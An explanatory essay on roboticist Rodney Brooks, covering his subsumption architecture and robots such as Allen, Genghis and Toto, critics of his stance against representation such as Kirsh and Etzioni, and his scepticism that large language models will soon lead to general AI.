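# Rodney Brooks on robots, representation and language models

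## How Brooks's robots worked

Rodney Brooks is an Australian-born roboticist who built a series of mobile robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from the mid-1980s and later co-founded iRobot, the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His robots got around ordinary rooms without a central model of those rooms, and he concluded from them that artificial intelligence researchers had misunderstood what intelligence is. More recently he has become prominent for doubting that large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems, are artificial general intelligence (AGI) or will soon lead to it. AGI means AI that can do about the full range of intellectual tasks a person can. His doubts stem partly from his work on robots. Brooks (1990) argued in *Elephants Don't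 Play Chess* that the hard part of intelligence is moving and sensing in a changing world, and that language, expert knowledge and reason are all rather simple once a creature can do that. This view gives him a reason not to take fluent text as a sign of general intelligence.

### The pipeline he rejected

When Brooks began, most robot builders worked within classical AI, which treats intelligence as the manipulation of symbols describing the world. This founding claim is called the symbol system hypothesis. A mobile robot built this way ran a pipeline of sensing, modeling, planning and acting. One program turned raw sonar or camera readings into a model of the room, a planner used the model to work out a series of steps toward a goal, and a last program carried out those steps through the motors. The roboticist Erann Gat (1998) recalled in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that research up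 to about 1985 focused almost entirely on modeling and planning, because carrying out a finished plan looked easy.

When a robot planned its steps in advance, the planning took time, and the room could change while the robot was computing. If one step came out differently from the plan, the robot went on to the next step anyway, in the wrong place. Gat called the result "running researcher syndrome", after the person chasing the robot to reach its emergency stop button.

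Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, also objected to pipelines on practical grounds. A pipeline does nothing until every stage exists, and a change to one stage tends to force changes in its neighbors. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, partly blamed hardware, arguing that the standard design of computers had shaped the field's view of thought.

Brooks instead divided the robot by activity. The 1986 paper lists eight levels of competence, numbered from 0. At the lowest level the robot avoids contact with objects. At the next three it wanders, then explores by heading for distant places that look reachable, then builds maps and plans routes. At the highest levels it reasons about objects and changes its plans accordingly, which is close to the goals of classical AI. Each level has its own layer of control running from sensors to motors, so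 a robot with only the bottom layer works. This is behavior-based robotics, which builds robots from many simple behaviors that each link sensing to action. Brooks also called it nouvelle AI. At the time of the paper he had finished levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2.

### The subsumption architecture

Brooks's method for stacking these behaviors is the subsumption architecture, in which a new layer can override signals in the layers below without changing the layers themselves. Its basic part is a finite state machine, a device that is always in one of a small, fixed number of states and moves to another when a particular event occurs. Brooks gave each machine a few registers, which hold values, and some timers. A message that arrives on an input wire replaces the value in a register. The machine can change state when a message arrives or a timer expires.

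In each state, a machine can do only one of three things: wait for an event, test its registers and branch to one of two other states, or compute something from the registers and put the result back in a register or onto an output wire. Every machine that Brooks had written by 1986 needed eight states or fewer.

Some machines receive sensor readings directly, and some send commands directly to motors. Otherwise, the machines communicate only through fixed wires. No machine can read another's registers, and there is no shared memory that could hold a model of the room. The machines are not synchronized and do not acknowledge messages, so a new message can overwrite an old one before the receiving machine has used it. Brooks reported that this happened quite often. It does little harm in a system that senses continually, because a newer reading will soon arrive.

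To add a layer, the builder leaves the tested machines unchanged and attaches new ones to their wires. A new machine can read a signal already on a wire, or supply a value to a register that previously held a constant. It can also override a signal by inhibition or suppression. Inhibition blocks a wire for a short time. Suppression blocks the wire and sends the new machine's message along it instead, and the receiving machine cannot distinguish the substitute from the original.

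In the 1990 version, the clocks on most of the robots tick every 0.04 seconds, and a wire carries at most one message per tick. An inhibiting or suppressing message holds the wire for two ticks, or 0.08 seconds, so an upper layer must keep sending messages to keep control. One message per tick is more than enough, but one every three ticks would leave a gap in each cycle when the lower layer's commands could reach the motors. In the 1986 version, a single message held the wire for a long period that the programmer set in advance. Under the 1990 rule, an upper layer that crashes stops sending messages, and the layer below is running the robot again about a tenth of a second later.

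### Allen's three layers

Allen, the first of the robots, was about 17 inches across and had a ring of twelve sonar sensors. A larger computer elsewhere in the laboratory did most of its computing and communicated with it by radio.

Its first layer avoids obstacles. Each sonar echo counts as a push away from the object that returned it, and the push weakens with the square of the distance. The layer adds the pushes as vectors, and if the total is above a threshold, the robot moves in the direction of the total. A separate reflex halts the robot if it is rolling forward and something is right in front of it.

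Suppose, for example, that one obstacle is 1 meter north of Allen and another is 2 meters east. The northern one pushes Allen south with a force of 1. The eastern one is twice as far away, so it pushes Allen west with a quarter of that force, 0.25. The combined force points about 14 degrees west of south, and Allen moves in that direction.

The second layer makes the robot wander. Every ten seconds or so it generates a random heading, which acts as a pull. Suppose the pull is 1.5 toward the east. The layer reads the first layer's total push from the wire and adds the pull, giving 1.25 eastward and 1 southward, a heading about 39 degrees south of east. It sends this heading toward the motors and suppresses the first layer's command. The obstacles still affect the heading because their pushes are part of the sum. If Allen came within half a meter of the eastern obstacle, the push from it would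 rise to 4 and outweigh the pull. The halt reflex also keeps running.

The third layer makes Allen explore by picking a distant spot and sending a heading toward it. This heading suppresses the second layer's random one and is combined with obstacle avoidance by the same addition. Suppose the spot is 5 meters due west and the pull is 2. The sum is now 2.25 westward and 1 southward, so Allen sets off about 24 degrees south of west. The third layer receives no signal about how obstacle avoidance changed its command, so it has to work that out from odometry, the record of how far the wheels have rolled and turned. After a meter on that course, Allen is about 0.4 meters too far south, and the layer sends a new heading about 6 degrees north of west.

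The real Allen spent a few hours roaming a laboratory and a machine room. With only the first layer running, it sat in open space until somebody came near, and two people together could herd it through doors or between rows of disk drives. With the third layer, it made detours around people who walked in front of it and still reached its destination. It hit nothing in several hours, though Brooks admitted that the people moving around it had been careful to move slowly. The exploring layer also used sonar to find open corridors, because the camera system Brooks had planned for this was not ready.

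Sometimes a bad sonar reading put the goal behind a wall. The pull of the goal and the push of the wall then nearly cancelled, and Allen stood still. Brooks needed no special rule to get it moving again, because one machine in the third layer started a new search for a corridor whenever the robot had been idle for a few seconds.

### Tom and Jerry, Herbert and Genghis

Tom and Jerry were two identical toy cars that showed how little computation the scheme needed. Each had four infrared sensors that detected only whether something was within a set distance. Every data path was one bit wide, and the whole three-layer program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. The top layer drove the car toward moving objects, while the bottom layer stopped it when anything got too close. Together, these layers made the car chase objects at a short distance, although no part of the program described that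 behaviour.

Herbert, a far more ambitious robot, wandered around offices looking for empty soda cans to take from people's desks. It had 24 small processors, a laser system for finding can-like shapes, and an arm. Jonathan Connell, then a graduate student of Brooks's, programmed the arm with 15 behaviors. No behavior sent messages to any other. Each took its input from sensors, and a fixed network determined which commands reached the motors. The can finder drove the robot until the arm was lined up with a can, but it sent no signal to the arm. Instead, the arm behaviors monitored the wheels and started moving the arm when the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can and the arm would retract just as if the robot had found the can itself.

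Brooks presented this as an advantage, since a robot with no expectations about the next step can benefit from luck and adjust when something changes. The drawback was poor reliability. Gat called Herbert "very unreliable" and knew of no record that it had ever completed a can retrieval without a flaw. He also relayed an objection from Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who had tried the architecture themselves. They argued that very similar states of the world can mean different things in different contexts. Herbert's wheels are a fair example, since their sensors give the same reading whether the robot has stopped because a can is within reach or for some other reason.

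Genghis was a walking robot that weighed about a kilogram. It had six legs, each with one motor to swing it forward and back and another to raise and lower it. In *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, Brooks (1989) described how he built its control system machine by machine, to a total of 57. Basic walking uses 32 of these machines. Thirty are local, five to each leg, and only two coordinate the legs as a group.

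One of the two coordinating machines sends lift signals in a fixed pattern. Each signal raises a leg, and a local reflex swings any raised leg forward. The second machine continually adds up the swing angles of all six legs. To keep the sum at zero, it moves the other legs back slightly when one goes forward. Those legs are on the ground, so their backward push moves the body forward. Another local reflex then lowers the raised leg. Brooks changed the gait by replacing a single machine. Lifting the legs three at a time every 1.2 seconds gives the tripod gait seen in insects, and lifting a different leg every 0.4 seconds gives a ripple from back to front.

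No part of Genghis computes the position of its body, or even of a whole leg, since separate parts of the network control the two motors on each leg. The first version walked but pitched and rolled badly on rough ground. Brooks then added machines that eased off any leg under too much load, and tested the robot on a flat surface with one obstacle 5 centimeters high. The standard deviation of the tilt sensor's pitch readings over 12 seconds fell from 3.592 to 2.325. Two more machines, which corrected a tendency to sag on slopes, reduced it to 1.921. These figures support his claim that each addition improved a robot that already worked, though one obstacle is a very easy course.

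With the last additions, Genghis waited until its infrared sensors detected something moving, then followed it. A single steering machine turned the robot toward the activity by shortening the backward stroke of the legs on that side. Genghis could follow a slowly walking person, although none of the messages to the legs referred to a person or to following.

### How far the approach went

By 1987 Brooks had run at most three layers on a physical robot, and he aimed to reach insect-level intelligence within two years. His robot Genghis was walking by the autumn of 1988. It successfully imitated how an insect walks, but an insect also has to feed itself and find a mate.

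Prescott and Redgrave (1996), in *Layered control architectures*, described Brooks's architecture as widely copied. But in 1990 Brooks wrote that the field soon had to work out how to combine more than about a dozen behaviors so that they work together productively. He said that this bore on whether the approach could scale even in principle. The number of parts turned out not to be the obstacle. Brooks and Stein (1993), in *Building Brains for Bodies*, mentioned a later six-legged robot, by Cynthia Ferrell, that ran more than 1,500 parallel processes on one processor. But the range of things a robot could do did not grow in the same way. By Gat's account, no robot with a pure subsumption design ever matched Herbert.

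Hartley and Pipitone attributed this to the way upper layers connect to the internal wiring of lower ones, so that even a small change to a low-level behavior, or to the vehicle, can require redesigning the whole controller. Brooks's rule against altering a finished layer protects the lower layers from the upper ones, but changes underneath can still disrupt the layers above. Hartley and Pipitone also found cases where the lower layer should take priority, such as when it has detected a danger that the upper layer ignores. Genghis already had a partial remedy, a type of connection called defaulting, in which the original signal takes priority over the new one.

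Gat was not a neutral judge, because he helped develop the designs that came next, but he had working robots as evidence. Tooth, finished in 1989, and Rocky III, an outdoor robot from 1990, collected small objects in dozens of trials without a failure. Their upper layers gave the lower layers advice or parameters instead of overriding their results. Gat acknowledged that Herbert's task was harder, because it had to find its cans by vision. Neither Tooth nor Rocky III could switch to a new task without being reprogrammed.

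Around 1991 three groups, one of them Connell's, arrived largely independently at the same solution. They put a fast reactive layer, much like Brooks's, at the bottom and a slow planner at the top. A sequencer between them chose which behavior to run at each moment and handled failures. Gat explained the division by the information each part keeps. The reactive layer stores almost nothing, the sequencer stores what has happened, and the planner works with predictions. A robot needs some memory because its sensors fail. Sonar can glance off a smooth wall and return no echo, and a robot that reacts only to current readings may then drive into a wall it detected a second earlier.

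One of these hybrids, Alfred, entered a 1993 contest in which robots had to work out where they were in a maze, find a coffeepot and deliver it. Alfred could not detect a coffeepot, so people had to tell it when one was near, but it was still the only robot to complete the event. One person had written all the code specific to the contest in three days. The planner was a simple exhaustive search, which was enough because the lower layers handled the driving. In 1998 Gat called the three-layer design the de facto standard. He thought both camps had overreached, since planning had proved insufficient for intelligent behavior but this did not show that robots could do without it. He seems to have been right about the engineering, as Brooks's reactive layers became a standard part of robots, with planners added back on top of them.

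Brooks had also always wanted his machines to be useful. In *Physical Artificial Life* (1993), he hoped for robots that could survive for months without human interference. The nearest to this was the Roomba, launched in 2002 by iRobot, the company he had founded in 1990 with Colin Angle and Helen Greiner. Early models kept no map and cleaned a floor with a few behaviors, such as spiraling outward, following a wall and turning away after a bump. This suited the job because a robot that crosses a room often enough will clean most of it. In 2015 iRobot released a Roomba that built a map, which let it clean in orderly rows and move from room to room.

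At MIT, meanwhile, Brooks had moved from insect-like robots to a humanoid one. In 1993 he and Lynn Andrea Stein proposed a robot, soon named Cog, with vision, hearing, a dexterous arm and "the beginnings of language". They planned a five-year project to build a prototype of a general-purpose robot and to understand human cognition. Cog was to learn from its own bodily experience and progress to more abstract tasks. Brooks and Stein were less strict about symbols than Brooks had been in 1990, and expected the higher levels to be much more symbolic in some experiments. Brooks told MIT News in 1994 that he would count the project a success when the graduate students "feel bad about switching off the robot". Joanna Bryson, a member of the group, wrote in *Joanna's Cog Page* (1995) that the target was something approaching human intelligence, at least that of a six-month-old child.

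Brooks, Ferrell and colleagues (1998) reported on a physical robot, Cog, which had a head, a torso and arms but no legs. Cog could follow a moving object with its eyes, and it learned to point at things it saw. It nodded back at people who nodded to it, and it could turn a crank or work a Slinky toy with its arms. The group built these skills separately, and they never combined into anything like the general abilities of a small child.

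## The argument for intelligence without representation, and its early critics

*Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) makes two claims, one much stronger than the other. Brooks wrote the paper in 1987, when he had built only a few robots. A representation is something inside a system that stands for something in the world, such as an entry in a robot's memory that stands for a door.

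Brooks concluded that, at the level of simple creatures, explicit models of the world get in the way and a robot does better to keep sensing the world itself. He offered his working robots as evidence.

The other claim, which Brooks called a hypothesis, is about intelligence in general. It holds that representation is the "wrong unit of abstraction" for the "bulkiest parts" of an intelligent system. Classical AI divided a mind into modules that passed descriptions of the world to one another. One group could then write a planner and another a vision program, as long as both agreed on the form of the descriptions. Brooks thought this convenience was the main reason the field cared so much about representation. Each of his own modules produced a behavior, so few descriptions had to pass between them.

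A reader can accept the claim about simple creatures and still reject the hypothesis. A robot that avoids chairs without a map shows little about how a person plans a journey, so Brooks needed other arguments to extend the claim to people.

### Who does the hard part

One of these arguments is that AI researchers had been doing the hard part themselves. In a standard planning problem of the time, a hungry person sits on a chair in a room where bananas hang just out of reach. The program received this scene as a few symbols, such as PERSON, CHAIR and BANANAS, and facts, such as that a person can stand on a chair. It only had to search for a series of steps. A young child shown a photograph of the scene can also suggest climbing on the chair, but first has to pick out the chair, whatever its shape or covering, and ignore nearly everything else in the room. Brooks held that this abstraction,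 which the researchers had done before the program started, is the essence of intelligence.

He made a similar complaint about MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed bacterial infections. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient's aorta had ruptured and the patient was losing a pint of blood a minute, it would look for a bacterial cause. MYCIN worked well only when a person had already decided the patient had an infection.

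Brooks also doubted that people can learn much about intelligence by observing their own thoughts. He told a story about flight researchers from the 1890s who spend a few hours in the passenger cabin of a Boeing 747 in the 1980s. Back home, they work on seats and double-paned windows, which they had noticed, and leave out the engines and wings. Brooks suggested that AI had likewise copied the reasoning people notice in themselves and left out the less visible mechanisms that intelligence depends on. The story illustrates his worry well but gives no evidence for it, since a critic could reply that reasoning is as essential to intelligence as engines are to flight.

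### The evolutionary timescale

Brooks based his view that reasoning and language are the easy part of intelligence on the timescale of evolution. By his figures, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish and other vertebrates about 550 million years ago, and insects 450 million years ago. Mammals followed 250 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago. Agriculture is about 10,000 years old, though Brooks gave 19,000 in his 1990 paper. Writing is less than 5,000 years old, and expert knowledge a few hundred. If the history of life took one day, insects would appear shortly before nine in the evening, humans about a minute before midnight, and agriculture in the last quarter of a second.

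The figures support Brooks's argument less than they seem to. Nearly 3 billion of the 3.5 billion years passed before the first fish, and for most of that time life consisted of single cells, which had to develop their chemistry long before any animal had to find its way around. A fair comparison starts with animals, and it still gives hundreds of millions of years for moving and sensing against 2.5 million for humans. But time is a doubtful measure of difficulty, since a late step may be quick either because it is easy or because something new has sped up the process.

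In 1990 Brooks considered a version of this objection, that symbols may have been the key invention in evolution and that progress was fast once they appeared. If so, AI researchers could skip the early stages and start with symbols. Brooks answered that robots built around symbols performed worse than his own. He also argued that a machine's symbols will not match what its sensors can detect or what its motors can do unless a designer first connects the machine carefully to the physical world.

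This answer depends on how fair the comparison was. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks reported that Allen had outperformed the Stanford Cart, an earlier robot that planned its routes, on comparable tasks with much less computation. He acknowledged in a footnote that Allen's tasks were of a different class from those of Shakey, a planning robot built at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s. Shakey could not have done what Allen did, and Allen could not have planned how to push boxes from room to room.

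The cognitive scientist David Kirsh proposed another reason for the speed in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991). He pointed out that people who have language can pass on what they learn, and that culture transmits information much faster than genes do. On this account, progress over the last few thousand years was fast because each generation could build on the knowledge of the one before, so its speed is weak evidence of how hard it is to build a machine that reasons. Brooks's point about badly connected symbols may still be right, but it is a point about engineering that the timescale does not establish.

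### Grounding, and the elephant

In 1990 Brooks turned his view into a rule for building machines, which he called the physical grounding hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world. The builder has to connect the machine to the world through sensors and actuators (motors and other parts that act). The machine must get all its knowledge from the sensors and express all its goals as physical action, so typed input and output do not count.

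One reason concerns meaning. A program that stores an encyclopedia can explain a symbol only through other symbols, which need explaining in turn. Brooks borrowed from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith the idea that this regress never ends inside the program, and held that contact with the world stops it. His other reason was honesty in research. Someone writing a simulation can assume that perception works and that small errors do not matter, but building a physical robot tests those assumptions. Brooks reported that many problems that had seemed important, especially puzzles calling for symbolic reasoning, rarely came up on real robots, while perception and action were much harder than expected.

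The hypothesis leaves room for representations, since it says how a system should acquire them. Brooks added that, in his experience, the need for traditional symbolic representations soon fades entirely once a designer accepts the hypothesis. He explained this with the slogan "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that senses it often enough doesn't need a copy. The slogan is convincing for an obstacle in front of a robot, but much less so for a room the robot left a minute ago or for what will happen if it pushes a door, because its sensors can't detect either.

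*Elephants Don't Play Chess* introduced the hypothesis, and its title answers a complaint Brooks often heard at his talks. Someone in the audience would name a task his robots could not do and conclude that researchers should go back to symbols. Brooks replied that nobody faults a medical program for failing to climb mountains, and that it is just as unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it does not play chess. He was defending the choice to start with simple abilities, not claiming that chess or reasoning is unimportant, and he admitted that he and his colleagues hoped to solve the whole problem in the end.

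Brooks acknowledged that both sides were relying on hope. Classical AI researchers had demonstrated sophisticated reasoning in very simple worlds and hoped it would carry over to complicated ones. Brooks had built robots that did simple things in complicated worlds, and he hoped the same methods would carry over to sophisticated tasks. That is a good reason to let both sides continue, but not a reason to expect that the robots will eventually play chess.

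### Situated and embodied

In 1991 Brooks distinguished two properties that most people treat as one. A situated robot responds to the world as it is at that moment, rather than to an abstract description of it. An embodied robot has a body whose actions immediately affect what it senses. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, gave examples showing that a machine can have either property without the other.

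A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers is neither situated nor embodied. A robot thrown into the air that moves its limbs to cancel its spin before a net catches it is embodied but not situated. It has to deal with its body's momentum, but its only sensor measures its own motion, not its surroundings. A robot face that talks with a person and adjusts its words, tone and expression to how the person speaks and moves is situated but not really embodied, because it never pushes against anything. Carter, a warehouse robot made by Brooks's company Robust.AI, is both situated and embodied. It steers around people and vehicles, and a person holding its handle can push it anywhere with a light touch, however heavy its load.

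The distinction between being situated and being embodied matters to Brooks because he thinks much current work on robots neglects embodiment. In his view, the usual ways of training robots to walk and handle objects ignore forces and inertia or try to cancel them out, so the robots are only situated. A robot that helps an old person out of bed cannot work this way because it has to feel and respond to the person's weight.

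### What he denied, and what Toto could do

Many readers took Brooks to mean that an intelligent machine contains no representations at all, and criticized him for it. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks called this criticism invalid. He had rejected traditional AI's representation schemes and explicit representations of a robot's goals, but not partial models of the world. He pointed to a passage in his earlier paper in which each layer extracts only the aspects of the world relevant to it.

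Brooks ruled out one kind of model, which was central, symbolic and manipulable. A single store served the whole robot and held a named entry for each object, and a program could copy, combine and search through its parts. Brooks preferred representations tied to what the robot was doing. He cited Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that played a video game in which bees chase a penguin. A traditional program would give each bee a name, such as Bee-27, and track it. Pengi used something closer to "the bee that is chasing me now", so nothing in the program needed to change if a different bee took over the chase.

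Toto, a robot programmed by Maja Matarić in Brooks's laboratory, shows how much representation Brooks was willing to accept. It used twelve sonar sensors and a compass to build a map of an office floor, which it then used to get about. Its lower layers followed walls and avoided collisions, and another layer recognized landmarks, such as a wall, a corridor or an area of clutter. Above that was a set of identical small networks, initially unassigned. When Toto found a new landmark, a free network assigned itself to that place and formed links with the networks for neighboring places, and these linked networks were the map. Each network compared its predictions with the landmarks Toto was detecting, and became more active when its place matched the robot's position.

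To send Toto somewhere, a person pressed a button. The network for the destination became excited, and the excitation spread from neighbor to neighbor, adding up the distance as it went. Suppose Toto is beside a wall and can reach its goal, a corridor, by a 9-meter route past some clutter or a 6-meter route along a second wall. Excitation reaches Toto's current location by both routes, but the total is lower for the second, so the robot heads for the second wall. When it gets there, the network for that wall takes over and supplies the next heading. No part of the robot stores a list of the whole route. If a person set several goals at once, Toto went to the nearest.

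Matarić later added expectations about which landmark should come next, so Toto could find its place on the map again after getting lost. Brooks concluded that such systems can predict, plan and have goals without central, manipulable or symbolic representations. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, published the same year, he also counted representations among the approach's achievements.

Toto's map is a representation by any ordinary standard. Its parts stand for places, its links show which places are next to each other, and the robot uses it to reach places it cannot sense. Toto refutes the thesis if the thesis means that robots should do without representations. The thesis survives only as a less radical claim about the form representations should take. The form still matters in practice. Toto could use its map to get from place to place, but another behavior could not take the map apart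 to work out, say, how many corridors the floor had.

Some colleagues suspected that Brooks was exaggerating to make a point and that he privately expected to add a reasoning system later. He denied this and wrote in 1991 that his approach could "be extended to cover the whole story", including human intelligence, and that whether he was right was an empirical question. This claim went well beyond his 1987 hypothesis, which covered only the "bulkiest parts". He had softened his position on symbols by the 1993 Cog proposal.

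### Kirsh's reply

Kirsh had written his reply by the end of 1987, and the journal printed it directly after Brooks's paper. He began with the meaning of "representation". The wires in Brooks's robots carried signals that changed when things in the world changed. If that is enough for a signal to represent something, Kirsh noted, then Brooks relied on representations too.

Brooks had anticipated this. He wrote that a number on one of his wires means nothing until an observer looks at both the machine that sends it and the machine that receives it. He added that an extremist might call this an implicit representation, but he was not happy with the term, since no program reasoned with these numbers or matched them against rules. The disagreement is mostly about the word "representation", and Kirsh did not press it. He accepted that Brooks's real target was symbolic representation and argued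 about concepts instead.

Kirsh used "concept" to mean the ability to find what several things have in common and combine it freely with other ideas. Someone with the concept of red can think of a red apple or red paint, including ones they have never seen. He took Brooks to be claiming that perhaps 97% of human activity needs no concepts, and he considered the case for this generously. A jigsaw puzzle shows how such activity could work. It requires a well-trained eye but no planning ahead, because a player can see or feel whether a piece fits and never has to remove a correct piece to make room for another.

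Many everyday activities, unlike a jigsaw, depend on things a person cannot sense at the time. Someone making tea for guests has to get out enough cups and stack the tray so that it will survive the walk to the parlor, but cannot sense the number of guests or the walk while in the kitchen. Kirsh listed other activities in which the immediate situation does not determine what to do, such as predicting what other people will do, guarding against future dangers, following a new recipe and holding a conversation. Someone who hears that a friend has broken both legs will expect a person on crutches, and can recognize the friend from a distance. It is hard to see how a robot could use such news without a lasting record of the friend that it can update.

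Kirsh also argued that representations make perception, learning and control possible, or at least easier. A robot retracing its steps has to recognize from behind an object it first saw from the front. To pick up an unfamiliar object, it has to judge where the weight lies, where to grip and how slippery the surface is. A table listing the right grip for every combination of these factors would be enormous, so the robot does better to work them out as it goes. Kirsh said these intermediate results are not concepts, though they are more general than the small, specialized readings Brooks favored.

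What a robot learns about one object is hard to transfer to another. If a hand finds soda cans by a streak of red and a shiny circle, nothing it has learned will help with a coffee cup, because the two objects are alike only at a more abstract level, as things of a certain size to grasp. Control also becomes harder the more goals a robot has. A household robot making a midnight snack could act on its strongest need, putting hunger before thirst until it has eaten. But people also weigh taste, diet and the prospect of a better meal tomorrow, and Kirsh saw no way to do this without representing the options and comparing them.

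Brooks defended his position against much of this criticism by arguing that looking things up in memory and reasoning about them takes too long in a changing world. Kirsh replied that a speaker composing a sentence chooses among dozens of words within hundreds of milliseconds, and that the choice must involve concepts of some kind. He admitted that nobody knew how people do this, but the example still shows that conceptual processing can be fast, which refutes the general argument that it is too slow to guide action.

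Brooks later observed that neurons take no more than about 1,000 steps a second, so whatever the brain does in half a second can involve at most about 500 steps in a row. He took this as a reason to build broad, shallow networks. But people speak with the same neurons, so the observation fits Kirsh's example better than Brooks's own conclusion. It suggests that a broad, shallow network can handle concepts, which Kirsh had allowed for when he wrote that a system might have concepts without passing language-like symbols around inside it.

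Toto counters one part of Kirsh's case, since it acted on places beyond the reach of its sensors and predicted upcoming landmarks without symbols in the usual sense. But it could not take advice or apply what it had learned to a different kind of task, so Kirsh's argument still holds on those points. In *From earwigs to humans*, a title that echoes Kirsh's, Brooks (1997) conceded that behavior-based robots had so far mostly emulated insect movement and navigation.

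Later sympathizers tried to close the gap in other ways. The philosopher Andy Clark (2005), in *Beyond the Flesh*, argued that people manage abstract thought by making diagrams, models and above all words stand in for absent things, so that they can deal with those things using their basic skills of perceiving and acting. This keeps much of Brooks's picture but gives symbols a central role. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, considered Brooks's approach promising for fully intelligent agents but not for conscious ones, and therefore not for human-like AI.

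### Etzioni's software robots

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni accepted that AI should study complete agents in real environments, but asked why they had to be physical. In *Intelligence without Robots* (Etzioni, 1993), he argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. He proposed software robots, or softbots, that live in an operating system or a database. His group at the University of Washington was building one for the UNIX operating system. Its sensors were commands that report something, such as listing the files in a directory, and its actuators were commands that change something, such as moving a file.

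Softbots are cheap, and researchers can repeat experiments with them many times without repairing anything. *Building Softbots for UNIX*, by Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, also presented them as a way to get beyond toy tasks, such as stacking blocks, without years of groundwork. The softbot could not know every file on the system, so it had to plan with incomplete information and mix planning with action as it found out more. Etzioni complained that Brooks's robots pulled researchers away from these classical AI problems toward the mechanics of seeing and moving.

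In Brooks's terms, a softbot is arguably situated but not embodied. Other users can change the files while it works, so it cannot rely on a fixed description of its world, as classical programs did in one of Brooks's main complaints about them. Etzioni was right that a researcher can study this without a robot. But the designers of the operating system have already divided the softbot's world into objects and labeled them, so a directory listing gives it a set of names, each standing for one file. Brooks accused researchers of doing the same work for their programs when they wrote CHAIR and BANANAS.

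## Why Brooks doubts that language models will soon lead to AGI, and how his forecasts have fared

LLMs learn from text, in which people have already divided the world into things and named them, much as the designers of UNIX did for Etzioni's softbot. Brooks could have based his case against near-term AGI on that alone, but he has mostly argued on other grounds, such as how badly people judge machines and how long technologies take to mature. He accepts that AGI is possible. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), he wrote that he would never have started working on AI otherwise, but he thought researchers were much further from AGI than many pundits said.

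Brooks used "AGI" to mean autonomous agents that operate much as living beings do, with an ongoing existence. The usual definition covers only intellectual tasks, so a system could meet it without a body or an ongoing existence between conversations. Several of his arguments are stronger against AGI in his sense than in the usual one.

### Performance and competence

Brooks's best-known argument is that people can misjudge AI's promise by mistaking performance for competence. It goes back at least to *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015). Performance is what a system does on a given task, and competence is the wider ability that people infer from it. The inference usually works for people because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can summarize a contract in clear English, for example, can almost certainly count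 its pages. A machine may have one of these abilities without the other.

In his January scorecard, Brooks (2025) gave the example of Watson, the IBM program that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM planned a medical assistant based on Watson, possibly within 18 months, and doctors and health executives began asking Brooks about the future of medicine. He told them, correctly, that medicine would stay much the same.

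In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brooks also argued that rare events make open worlds, such as roads, harder for AI than closed ones, such as chess. More computing power was eventually enough to win at chess because no surprise pieces can appear, but a driver may meet a tornado or a flying sheet of styrofoam. People handle such things with abilities that have nothing to do with driving. A system without those abilities needs training for every rare event, which Brooks expects to take decades.

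In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (2025), Brooks applied the point about competence to LLMs, arguing that their fluent language leads people to expect cheap white-collar labor. This explains why people might overrate an LLM, but it doesn't show how capable the LLM is. People can also make the reverse mistake, seeing a model fail at something easy and concluding that it cannot do anything hard.

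Several of Brooks's claims about what AI systems can do have aged badly. In 2017 he wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. By January 2026 he was praising the "real progress" of AI coding assistants. In 2024 he wrote that LLMs "cannot reason at all", and in January 2025 that they are often essentially looking up the question in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. AI systems have since produced computer-checked proofs of long-open mathematical problems, which looking things up cannot explain because there was no answer to find. Brooks could still say that people reason differently, but that would not limit what the systems can achieve.

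In the same 2025 scorecard, Brooks wrote that LLMs seem to infer a representation partly independent of any one human language, which is how they can translate. He called this miraculous, since nobody really understands why it works, and his own account does not explain it well.

### Answers that only sound right

In January 2026 Brooks argued that an LLM produces something that sounds like an answer, whether or not it is true, because it has learned which word is likely to come next. He had once asked ChatGPT how to make a compiler work on Apple's M1 chips, and it gave him detailed instructions with plausible names for library functions that did not exist. LLMs have invented legal precedents for the same reason, and lawyers have cited them in briefs.

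Brooks proposes boxing LLMs in, or surrounding them with other mechanisms that limit or check what they do. He wrote that boxing them in makes things better, whereas more training does not necessarily do so.

Brooks's description fits a model that has only learned to predict text. Developers now usually add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Suppose a model writes 100 programs for one task and 20 of them pass the tests. Training then makes the choices in those 20 more likely and those in the other 80 less likely. The model still produces one word at a time, but after many rounds its probabilities favor words that lead to working programs, not just words that people tend to write.

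The invented functions in Brooks's program would have failed such a test at once, as they did when he tried to link it. A coding assistant can also run the test while it is working and fix the mistake before the user sees it. This second use is boxing in, and Brooks cites coding assistants as a success for his approach. But the first use changes the model itself, so boxing in is only part of the reason these assistants improved.

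His objection is stronger where no automatic check exists. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, although they expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Someone who asks an LLM for advice on a business plan can't test the answer quickly, as a programmer can by running code. Brooks is right that such uses need safeguards, but a system that needs them can still be very capable.

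### Memory and an ongoing existence

Brooks also objects that an LLM does not retain its experience. In January 2024 he noted that ChatGPT's only updatable memory was its token buffer, the text it is currently working from. Two years later he wrote that a coherent long-term companion would need some form of episodic memory (a record of particular past events) and probably a model that keeps updating. He thought such a companion should know what has changed since yesterday and what has not, especially if it will look after vulnerable people.

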